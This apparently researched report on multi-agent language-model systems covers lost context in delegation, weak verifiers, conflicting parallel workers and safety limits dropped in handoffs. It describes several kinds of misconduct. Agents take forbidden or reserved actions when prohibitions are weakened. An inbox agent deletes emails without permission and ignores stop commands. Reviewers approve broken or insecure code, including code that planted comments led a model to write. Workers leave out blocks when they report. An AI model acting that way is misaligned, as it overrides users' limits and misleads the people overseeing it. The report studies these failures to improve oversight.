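Half of the question sets covered facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. The other half covered facts from 2025 and 2026, which the models could not have learned in training. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all released in 2025, in four setups:

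- **No tools.** The model answers from memory.
- **Single agent.** The model can search the web and open pages.
- **Forced delegation.** An orchestrator without web access must send each fact to a worker that has it.
- **Optional delegation.** The orchestrator may answer from memory or send the fact to a worker.

The orchestrator and its workers used the same model. Each worker received only its brief and returned only its final answer to the orchestrator. The table shows the share of facts the models got right, averaged over all four models and all four kinds of question.

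| Setup | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation matched the single agent on older facts but fell 9 points behind on recent ones, although both had the same search tools. It did worse in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question type and period, better in 10 and equally well in one.

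Some of the loss began in the brief, where the orchestrator changed the question. The questions about books listed titles without saying that they were books. An orchestrator could work this out from the full list, but each worker received only one title, so the orchestrator often told the worker what kind of work it was. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 asked its worker for the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The worker answered 2015, which is correct for the song.

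When GPT-5 had to delegate and added to the brief what kind of work a book was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for recent ones. When it worked as a single agent, 63% of such additions to its searches for recent books were right. But the agent that made the wrong additions also saw the search results alongside the original question, so it could notice the mismatch.

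GPT-5's score on recent growth rates dropped the most, from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. In one case, the orchestrator told a worker to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the worker because of its policy on automated visitors. The worker didn't report the block, and the orchestrator repeated the request and ran into the same obstacle. The test accepted only answers within 0.1 percentage points of the World Bank's figure, so a worker that used another source could easily be marked wrong, which may explain part of the drop.

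Across all the questions, when a website refused access to a page, the single agent got 73% of the affected facts right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. When a page opened but contained no usable text, the figures were closer, at 60%, 50% and 45%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the missing error messages, because the three setups didn't hit blocked pages on the same facts. The single agent could also spend more searches on a difficult fact, while each worker had only two.

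Orchestrators sometimes didn't accept workers' correct answers. Without the sources behind an answer, an orchestrator has little basis for trusting it. When a gpt-oss-120b worker correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the orchestrator wrote in its reasoning that the year was 2022 and that "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators openly disagreed with at most 0.3% of correct answers. Much more often, they requested the same fact again, which happened after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about recent ones.

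Repeated checks are sometimes sensible because workers make mistakes, but they can also prevent a system from finishing. Ma and colleagues saw workers return the correct answer, but the agent responsible for revising the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out.

As a simple remedy, the researchers told workers to name any page they could not open, then repeated the growth-rate questions with two models. GPT-5's score rose by 8 points to 0.51 when delegation was optional and by 9 points to 0.44 when it was forced, still far below the 0.89 it reached as a single agent. gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 0.70 to 0.62 with optional delegation and from 0.73 to 0.64 with forced delegation. With only 30 questions per period, three of these four changes were within the original scores' margins of error, so it isn't clear that the instruction did anything.

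Qwen3-30B, which had the lowest average score as a single agent, did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons, by up to 25 points. Delegation also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.73 to 0.89 on older products and from 0.68 to 0.73 on recent growth rates.

The test makes delegation easy in one respect, because the facts are independent and the orchestrator barely has to plan. But it also gives delegation little chance to help, because looking up four or five facts may not fill a context enough to degrade a model's work much. The results show that a handoff can hurt performance even on simple tasks, but not how current models would do on long research projects.

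### What a reviewer can detect

A common safeguard is a reviewer, an agent that checks a worker's output before the orchestrator accepts it. But models omit shared background from reviewers' briefs even more often than from workers' briefs, so the reviewer may lack the fact that would expose an error.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, states this limit as a theorem. Suppose that several possible situations look identical to the reviewer. Each situation x has a set of valid actions C(x), such as approving the work or rejecting it. A rule that always leads to a valid action exists only if, for everything the reviewer might observe, the situations x₁, x₂ and so on behind it have at least one valid action in common:

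C(x₁) ∩ C(x₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

Someone reviewing the retailer's deletions might face either of two such situations. In one, Dana has asked to keep the orders of forty customers, and in the other, nobody has asked for any exceptions. Approval is right only in the second situation and rejection only in the first. Because the brief, the database and the worker's report are the same in both, the reviewer can't guarantee the right verdict by thinking harder. If the reviewer can also reply "first confirm that there are no exceptions", that response may be valid in both situations, which makes a guarantee possible again.

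Although the theorem rules out a guarantee of success, a reviewer who approves everything will usually be right if exceptions are rare. But when k situations are equally likely and no action is valid in more than one of them, the best possible success rate is 1/k.

Heng tested this on 40 tasks in which agents had to name the current value of a shared setting. The log did not show the latest change, so three values were possible. Longer reasoning, added reviewers and majority votes produced 12 to 17 correct answers, not significantly better than the 13 or so expected by chance. When given one sentence describing the missing change, the model got all 40 right.

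Some errors are visible only in the worker's steps. In an example from *trajectory-judge* (2026), an agent refunds the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. Its reply to the customer is identical to the reply after a proper refund, so a reviewer who sees only the request and the reply can't detect the missing check.

A reviewer that sees the trace won't necessarily use it well. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) introduced faults into agents' work and compared automated reviewers. The faults included actions that silently failed to change anything and claims that didn't match the final state of the system. The score measured how much more often a reviewer flagged faulty runs than clean ones, so 1 is perfect and a negative score means the reviewer flagged clean runs more often.

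Even with the full trace, two reviewers, Gandalf and Autorubric, scored −0.10 and −0.20 on silent failures, and −0.27 and −0.94 on mismatched claims. A third, Sauron, compared the agent's actions with the final state and scored 1.00 on silent failures and 0.90 on mismatched claims. The full trace wasn't always necessary either, because some faulty steps leave signs in the final state. Without the trace, Gandalf still did well at judging whether agents had followed the required process.

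*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly found that independent judges and fresh checks of the environment were the two kinds of control that could address most of the failures it studied.

### Reviewers that have the full requirements

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, tested what happens when a reviewer does have the original request. They divided each task among three agents and used the operating system's file permissions to keep them in their roles:

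- **The planner** reads the full requirements but can't change the files or run commands.
- **The executor** edits the files and runs commands but receives only a short brief and the planner's messages.
- **The verifier** reads the full requirements, the finished files and the executor's logs, then approves or rejects the work.

Many tasks include conditions that appear only in the full requirements. The planner has to pass these on, and the verifier should notice if they get lost. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, the planner's messages contained 79% of the key terms from the requirements on average, but the executor's commands and their output contained only 24%. The 24% is a minimum, since an executor can follow a condition without repeating its wording.

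In a set of runs that mixed three small models across the roles, verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests. That rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Each model wrongly rejected fewer than 19% of the submissions that passed.

In an analysis of 384 wrong approvals, Claude Haiku 4.5 most often approved work without inspecting the executor's evidence. Gemini 3 Flash most often repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete without comparing it with the requirements. In both cases, the verifier had access to the information that would have exposed the problem.

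Verifiers gave no verdict in 942 runs, and counting those runs as non-approvals lowers the wrong approval rate to 22.3%. The verifiers also couldn't run the code, one of the best ways to check it, and a stronger model with that ability might do much better. Faulty tests don't explain the whole problem, because the rate was 38.7% on a smaller set of tasks whose tests the researchers had audited.

Verifiers could make the result worse. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average share of tests passed by 5.5 points. Adding the planner to a team without one raised it by 2.4 points. The researchers suggest that the verifier sometimes redirected or overwrote work that would have passed.

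Overall, the full team scored 0.5 points more than a single agent with access to everything, a difference that could be due to chance. The team led by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest and trailed by 6.8 to 10.1 points on the three-fifths where the single agent scored highest. Some of this pattern would appear even if the team had no advantage on hard tasks. Scores vary from run to run, so sorting tasks by the single agent's score puts its unlucky runs in the lowest group and its lucky runs in the highest.

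A comparison of 13 models on 90 tasks showed similar variation. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, completed 37.8% of the tasks as a team and 35.6% alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from working as a team, while Gemma 4 31B lost 5.6.

People approved flawed work too. Kim and colleagues had 11 teams of three people work on TeamBench tasks in the same roles, and every verifier approved the result. When the researchers retested the submissions, none passed every check, although one of the tests didn't run reliably outside the original environment. The median submission passed 83% of the checks. In 14 of 32 survey responses, team members listed missing information across roles, the problem the design was meant to create, among the main factors in the outcome. Only time pressure was listed more often.

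### Whether a reviewer should see the author's context

Giving the reviewer the author's whole conversation would supply all the missing background, but it can make the reviewer more lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same actions, including code, both in a fresh context as material from the user and as something the model itself had just produced.

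When models rated their own code in a fresh context, they rated working code above broken code in 99% of randomly chosen pairs. The figure fell to 92% when they rated the code later in the same conversation and to 89% when they rated it in the same response. The models mostly overrated the broken code.

The effect was stronger in some security tests. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in a code base, and these comments led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when it appeared to be the model's own earlier output. The bias appeared in all ten models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, though not in every setting. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce it.

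Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect in a fresh context, so the code's place in the conversation mattered more than whether the model knew it was the author. The bias also shrank or disappeared when the code came from another model or a person. A worker that reviews its own work at the end of its task is therefore the most exposed to this bias, while a different model that reads the worker's trace may be much less affected.

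*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four amounts of context. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Five errors were planted in each, and the same model then reviewed them. The last column, F1, combines the two percentages before it into one score that is high only when both are high.

| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found (%) | Findings that matched a planted error (%) | F1 (%) |
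|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| The work and the full conversation that produced it | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| The work and the original instructions, in a fresh context | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| The work, the full conversation and a first review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically clear. A second look helped more in a fresh context than in the old one, but the test didn't show that a fresh reviewer beats a single review in the original conversation. Every kind of reviewer missed more than 70% of the errors, at least by Song's automatic matching.

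The records are also weak. Song didn't keep the models' raw output. Song also excluded one run of single reviews in the original conversation, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the fresh review of the work alone would have been significantly better than all the others.

Reviewers could find many of the planted errors, such as wrong numbers and contradictions, from the work itself, without the history. Errors about whether the work suited its intended setting are closer to a missing condition like Dana's. Reviewers with the full conversation found 16% to 18% of these, while those in a fresh context found 9% to 13%. Song didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance, but it would be expected if the history supplies background that the work lacks.

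Kim and colleagues also gave all three agents a shared conversation while keeping their file permissions separate. These teams passed 48.0% of their runs, compared with 40.5% for teams with separate conversations, but too many runs were missing to draw a firm conclusion.

A reviewer can start in a fresh context with the user's request, any conditions added later and a way to inspect the result, but without the author's conversation or reasoning. The verifiers in *TeamBench* had most of this but couldn't run the code, and they still approved about half of the failing work they judged.

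## Parallel workers and conflicting decisions

A reviewer usually checks one worker's output at a time. Two workers' outputs can each pass this check and still not fit together, because each worker decided details that its brief left open without seeing what the other had decided.

### Choices that no brief mentions

Yan illustrated the problem in June 2025 with an orchestrator building a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first worker makes a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like it belongs in a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The orchestrator then has to combine the two.

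Yan argues that copying the user's request into both briefs is rarely enough. In a real product, the orchestrator has usually exchanged several messages with the user and looked things up before it divides the work, and any detail from those steps could change what a task means. His first principle is therefore to share full traces.

Even with full traces, workers that run at the same time can make conflicting decisions. Both might be told that the user wants Flappy Bird and still choose different drawing styles, because neither has chosen one when the orchestrator sends the briefs. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. A worker that draws the bird in blocky pixels has in effect chosen a style for the whole game, but the other worker has no record of that choice. The orchestrator could specify the style in the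 briefs, but it would have to foresee every such choice before work began.

Yan concluded that developers should by default rule out designs that break either principle. The simplest design that respects both is a single agent that works through the steps in order, with compaction for very long jobs. The game is an illustration, and Yan reports no failure rates for it. Cognition sells a coding agent, so Yan has practical experience of the problem and a commercial interest in how people build such systems.

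### Tests with pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how often such clashes occur on 652 programming tasks. Two agents add different features to the same program, each in its own copy, and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the copies and run the tests for both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent building both features.

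Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. The messages reduced clashes over the same lines of code but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that had received a clear account of their partner's work but carried on as if that work didn't exist.

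*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of clash. One occurs in complementary pairs, where the agents' code has to work together. Both agents must assume the same interface, the form in which one piece of code passes information to another. If one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other expects a dictionary, the code merges cleanly and then fails.

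In contradictory pairs, both requests require changes to the same code. One user might want sorting that ignores capitalization, while another wants the option to sort in descending order. A single line could do both, but each agent replaces the old line with a version that handles only the request it was given.

The agents in these tests worked for different users who had not coordinated. In one setup, an orchestrator received both requests and had to delegate each to a worker rather than write code itself. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final code met both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 ran on 85 of the 155 pairs. The columns for open models cover all 155 pairs and average six combinations of Claude Code or Codex with Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash or GLM 5.3 Flash.

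| Setup | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Orchestrator with a worker for each request | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Two agents in turn, on the same code | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| At once, knowing that the other exists | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
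| At once, with messages at checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| At once, with messages and the partner's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

Having the agents work one after the other cost about the same as having them work at the same time and recovered most of the loss, although Opus 4.8's gain on complementary pairs could be due to chance. The later agent could see the earlier one's choices in the code. Lack of skill explains little of the gap. When each agent could run the official tests for its own request, Opus 4.8 agents still met both requests in only 38% of contradictory pairs, compared with 98% for a single agent that had all the tests.

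The last row qualifies Yan's objection to copying requests, since agents that saw their partner's request did far better on contradictory pairs than agents that could only send messages. But the agents that saw both requests were also told to solve both problems together, so each did nearly the whole job. With Opus 4.8, this setup cost 2.7 times as much as the single agent on contradictory pairs. The requests in this test were also complete, whereas Yan is concerned about details elsewhere in the conversation.

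Extra history sometimes made things worse. When agents worked in turn and could also see a record of earlier edits, they overwrote each other's work in 30% of handoffs, up from 15%. They often mistook the recorded edits for failed attempts at their own task. The record contained the edits but not the request that prompted them, so this result is weak evidence about the full traces that Yan recommends.

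### Keeping the writing in one agent's hands

By April 2026, Cognition was running multi-agent systems. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported that his earlier observations still held for groups of agents that write in parallel. In the systems that worked, one agent made all the changes while others supplied information or advice. This single-writer rule follows from his second principle, because every edit involves a decision, and an agent that makes all the edits can take its earlier decisions into account.

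In one of Cognition's arrangements, a reviewer checks the code that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that the review works best when the reviewer starts with none of Devin's context. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and it can question choices that Devin accepted from the user, such as an insecure design. Its context is also shorter than Devin's, which may contain hours of commands and abandoned approaches.

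Devin, which has the user's instructions, decides which findings to act on. Yan considers this step essential because otherwise the two agents can loop, stray outside the task or undo something the user wanted. It is also the only step where a condition such as Dana's could be applied, since the reviewer doesn't have it.

There is little evidence for starting reviewers without context. Yan gives no false alarm rate and no figures for a reviewer that shares Devin's context, and Song's small test comparing reviewers with and without shared context found no clear difference.

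Another arrangement lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one when a problem looks hard. Here Yan recommends the opposite policy, giving the stronger model a fork of the whole context, because the cheaper model may not know which parts matter. Cognition's SWE-1.5 model was too weak to judge when to ask for help or what to ask. Pairing Claude and GPT models worked better, with gains in the hardest cases.

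Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among child agents. Without extra work from Cognition, managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and assumed that the children had the same context as they did. One child's discoveries didn't reach the others. This product seems to conflict with the single-writer rule, since the children presumably all write code. Perhaps the rule applies within each piece of the job, and the manager has to keep the pieces compatible. Yan calls looser groups, in which agents negotiate freely with one another, "mostly a distraction".

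All of this is a vendor's account of its own product, without controlled comparisons. Tests by Mediratta and colleagues offer some independent support for the rule, because two agents that took turns writing did much better on contradictory pairs than two that wrote at the same time. However, taking turns gives up the time that parallel work was supposed to save.

### Acting on a stale copy

A worker may also act on information that has gone out of date since the worker read it. Suppose the retailer's sales worker counts 50,000 orders over five years. The cleaning worker then deletes the oldest 20,000. When the sales worker adds up the revenue, it finds $900,000 from the remaining 30,000 orders and divides this by its earlier count of 50,000 to get an average order of $18. The true average was $30 both before and after the deletion. If either worker had finished before the other began, the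 report would have given the right average.

*CoAgent* (2026) borrows the term serializability from database research for the property this example lacks. When agents work at the same time, the result should match what they would have produced by working one after another in some order. Existing systems try to avoid such errors by running one agent at a time, dividing up what each agent may change, or giving each agent a copy and merging the copies at the end.

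Merging can miss a clash of this kind. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache of recently used prices and makes the existing update function remove any changed price from it. Another agent, unaware of the cache, adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database. Both changes work alone and merge without conflict, but when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service keeps returning the cached price of 100.

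The researchers created similar clashes with real functions from Django, a framework for building websites, for example by renaming a function that GPT-5.5's code had to call. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs. With a short, accurate message about the other change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the failure. Only one of 834 runs based on pairs of changes from Django's history failed in this way. Human reviewers had probably already made the historical changes compatible, while Xia and colleagues designed the other tasks to break, so neither rate indicates how often parallel agents clash in everyday work.

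Version numbers can catch some stale copies before they cause damage. In the system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), every file has a number that rises with each change, and an agent must state which version it expects when it writes. If anything the agent has read has since changed, the software refuses the write and returns the current text with a list of what is out of date. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

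The check has to cover everything the agent has read, because the stale item is often not the one the agent is changing. Only the sales worker writes to the sales report, so a check on that file alone would find nothing wrong. *S-Bus* (2026) addresses such cases and also gives an example of a clash that no merge can resolve. If one agent records that a design uses the PostgreSQL database and another records that it uses DynamoDB instead, no combined text can preserve both decisions, so a person or agent has to choose between them.

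Sending every agent the latest version of every document at each step keeps their copies current but uses many tokens. In *Token Coherence*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that five agents that each receive an 8,192-token plan at 50 steps process 2,048,000 tokens, most of them unchanged text. Parakhin proposes a method borrowed from computer processors, which mark a copy as invalid when another processor changes the original and fetch a new one only when they need it. The method also limits how many steps an agent may continue with an outdated copy. In simulations, it reduced token use by 84% to 95%, depending on how often the documents changed. The simulations measured only token use, not whether real agents would make fewer mistakes.

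### Evidence that no one joins

Workers can also fail when nothing changes and nobody writes, if the answer depends on combining facts that different workers hold. Psychologists have studied this in human groups since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members pool the facts that only one of them knows. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 analysis of such experiments by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

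*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for AI agents. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill can be reached by a driveway or walking trails, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails.

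Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups of agents with the facts divided among them were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%. On three of the tasks, human groups with divided facts were right 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in groups and 73.3% with all the facts.

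To find where the agents were failing, Li and colleagues made each one disclose everything it knew in its opening message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, and had failed mainly because they hadn't shared what they knew. Simply telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, and their accuracy was 46.7% on three tasks.

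GPT-4.1 agents did nearly as well with a short procedure as with full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted, and accuracy on the 18 tasks reached 80.0%.

HiddenBench is harsher than most delegated work in that the shared facts mislead by design and the agents aren't told that their information differs. An orchestrator has this information because it divided the material. But the test is easier in another way, because each agent has so few facts that it can disclose them all in one message, while a worker that has read fifty web pages has to choose what to report.

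*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computations that required them to exchange data. It divided the input for 30 kinds of problem among 2 to 100 agents, and each agent had to arrive at the full answer. Over 1,620 runs, the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

Agents did best on problems that only require combining partial results, such as finding the largest number. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 62.0% of these, but only 11.7% of problems such as sorting, where any agent may need data from any other. Two GPT-OSS-120B agents solved 41% of the harder problems, compared with 80% when one agent had all the data. When the data was scaled up for 50 agents, a single agent with all of it solved 26.7% and the group solved none.

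Liu and colleagues' analysis of about 300 runs only partly supports their conclusion that agents often obtain enough information but fail to combine it. In 86 of the runs, an agent had received all the data and still gave a wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. But in 112 runs, agents answered before they had collected enough data, including one that had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. Letting agents run code could prevent many arithmetic errors, but it would not supply data they never collected.

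### Tasks that divide well, and larger groups of coders

Workers avoid most of these problems when they only read and search independently. They can't overwrite each other's work, and when each answers a separate question, as in Anthropic's parallel search, the orchestrator can list the answers side by side. Yan observed in 2026 that most multi-agent systems still restrict workers to such tasks. Even these workers face the hidden-profile problem if the conclusion depends on a connection between their findings.

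Software is harder to divide because its parts have to work together. In *CooperBench*, success on a sample of 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied an orchestrator that could run up to 20 workers at once to build a complete program. On randomly chosen tasks, with models from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent.

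Parallel work helped soonest when the parts of a program didn't have to fit together right away. On NL2Repo, a benchmark that tests each part of a program separately, GPT-5.6 Sol with workers passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for a single agent. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so no test can pass until the file that connects the parts exists. The orchestrator wrote that file later than a single agent did, and delegation gave no early lead on this benchmark.

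Dividing a task among agents can leave a necessary part undone, as one run shows. An orchestrator was rebuilding the software that runs Lua programs. It wrote the core itself and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a worker. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were currently running, but no agent provided that access. A single agent also built a version, and 69 of the 76 tests that only its version passed depended on that record.

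Dividing the work can also improve the code. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines in a single file, while the orchestrator and its workers wrote 22 files and passed clearly more tests at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a case study because they made only one long run of each kind. But 2 of the 30 long runs by divided systems ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 by single agents.

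Some parallel projects have succeeded on a large scale. Lyu and colleagues cite a report that 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a working Linux kernel. The agents could compare its behaviour with that of GCC, an established compiler. This comparison can expose a conflict between two agents' decisions even if neither knew what the other had decided. Yan points out that such demonstrations have a simple, checkable measure of success, which most real software lacks.

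## Safety limits and purposes that workers cannot see

A worker can break a limit it was never told about without causing anything to fail, whereas a test will often fail when two workers' code doesn't fit together. The retailer's database, for example, runs just as well without the forty customers' orders.

Whether an action is safe often depends on facts outside the action. Deleting a file is routine cleanup if its owner asked for it, but a loss if the owner wanted to keep it. Sending a contract to a lawyer is routine or a breach of confidence, depending on whose lawyer it is. Scanning a server for weaknesses is an ordinary security check if the server's owner ordered it, but the same commands may be a crime if nobody did. To tell these cases apart, an agent needs to know who authorised the action, for what purpose and within what limits. Those facts are usually in the conversation with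 the user, which most workers never receive.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides a user's request into a goal and a boundary. One task's goal is to check a company's pending payments to suppliers and prepare them as a batch. Its boundary is that no payment goes out until the user approves and only the internal finance team may see the records. In the paper's account, an agent that delegates may pass on all or part of the authority the user granted, but never more. A worker can do everything the goal requires without knowing the boundary.

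### How a prohibition changes in a handoff

Dana's message to the retailer's orchestrator contained a prohibition (keep these forty customers' orders) and a reason (an open refund case). A brief could damage it in several ways:

- **It drops the prohibition.** "Remove everything older than three years."
- **It softens the prohibition.** "Remove everything older than three years, but be careful with refund cases." The worker now has the topic but no instruction to keep anything.
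- **It omits the reason.** "Remove everything older than three years, except for these forty customers." The worker would do the right thing today. If someone later tells it to free more space, it can't tell whether the exception still applies or whom to ask.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such prohibitions in simulated office tasks. One prohibited action was sending a vendor summary outside the company before the security team had approved it. One model call correctly identified the missing approval in every case, and another wrote the handoff. A third call then chose an action using the handoff, without access to the full company policy. In one example, the handoff described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The acting agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

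When the handoff copied the original finding, every limit stayed intact and no agent chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the unresolved approval to the next agent, 76.7% of the limits were weakened or lost, and agents chose the forbidden action 60.8% of the time. Summarising through several steps damaged 97.2% of the limits but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of cases. Across all handoff types, GPT-5.4 mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning did so in 58.3% of cases on average.

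These handoffs were designed to put pressure on the limits, and the acting agent was instructed not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle. The rates therefore don't estimate how often ordinary delegation goes wrong. Adding back only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding back only the unmet condition, such as the missing approval, left them at 73.4%. An agent may still go ahead when the handoff includes the reason for a limit but no longer forbids the action.

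Limits on sharing information can also be lost in summaries. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B summarise conversations that contained private facts, such as a medical appointment, and restrictions on their use. Ordinary summaries kept most of the restrictions. When limited to 25 words, the summaries completely omitted between 25% and 39% of the restrictions but none of the facts needed for the task.

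The researchers then varied the wording that accompanied a private fact. The table shows how many of 48 final outputs revealed that fact, based on a search for its wording and close variants.

| Wording passed on with the fact | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
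| It "is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A polite request worked nearly as well as an order. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent being able to read both as instructions. But "use discretion" doesn't specify what to avoid, and neither does "be careful with refund cases." Later agents can't be relied on to add the missing restriction. In a manual check of 40 handoffs written without any privacy cue, only three added one.

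### Limits across layers of delegation

*MasDrift* measures the same loss in working systems of agents. Each of its 600 office tasks gives agents tools both for the work the user wants and for actions the user has reserved. For example, an agent that has to draft a referral letter also has a tool to fax it. No one in these tasks tries to mislead the agents.

A single agent with the whole request took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Systems with an orchestrator did so in 11.7% of tasks on average, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. The two extra levels raised the completion rate by only 4.6 percentage points. Deeper systems also had more workers and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause. Networks of equal agents without an orchestrator took reserved actions in 0.7% of tasks but completed 86.1%, compared with 97.1% for systems with an orchestrator.

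Xu and colleagues conclude that coordination, not the underlying model, causes these failures, but one of their results complicates that conclusion. A team with a strong orchestrator and weaker workers took unauthorised actions in 12.5% of tasks, while a team that used the strong model in every role did so in 0.6%. Delegation leaves workers without the full context, but more capable workers seem much better at staying within limits despite this.

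Information can also be lost when workers report back to the orchestrator. Suppose the cleaning worker sees a refund note on some of the old orders but leaves it out of its report. The orchestrator then has Dana's message but no reason to connect it with the deletion. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Li and Wang that measured the loss of facts relevant to a financial policy. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 0% for a single agent to 85% for an orchestrator with workers.

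### The lost inbox instruction

Compaction caused the best-known incident of this kind. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to review her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent began to trash and archive hundreds of emails without asking.

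"During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her, so the diagnosis rests on her own account. Her explanation covers only how the deletions began. Her screenshots show the agent continuing after she had told it to stop several times, which losing an earlier instruction can't explain on its own.

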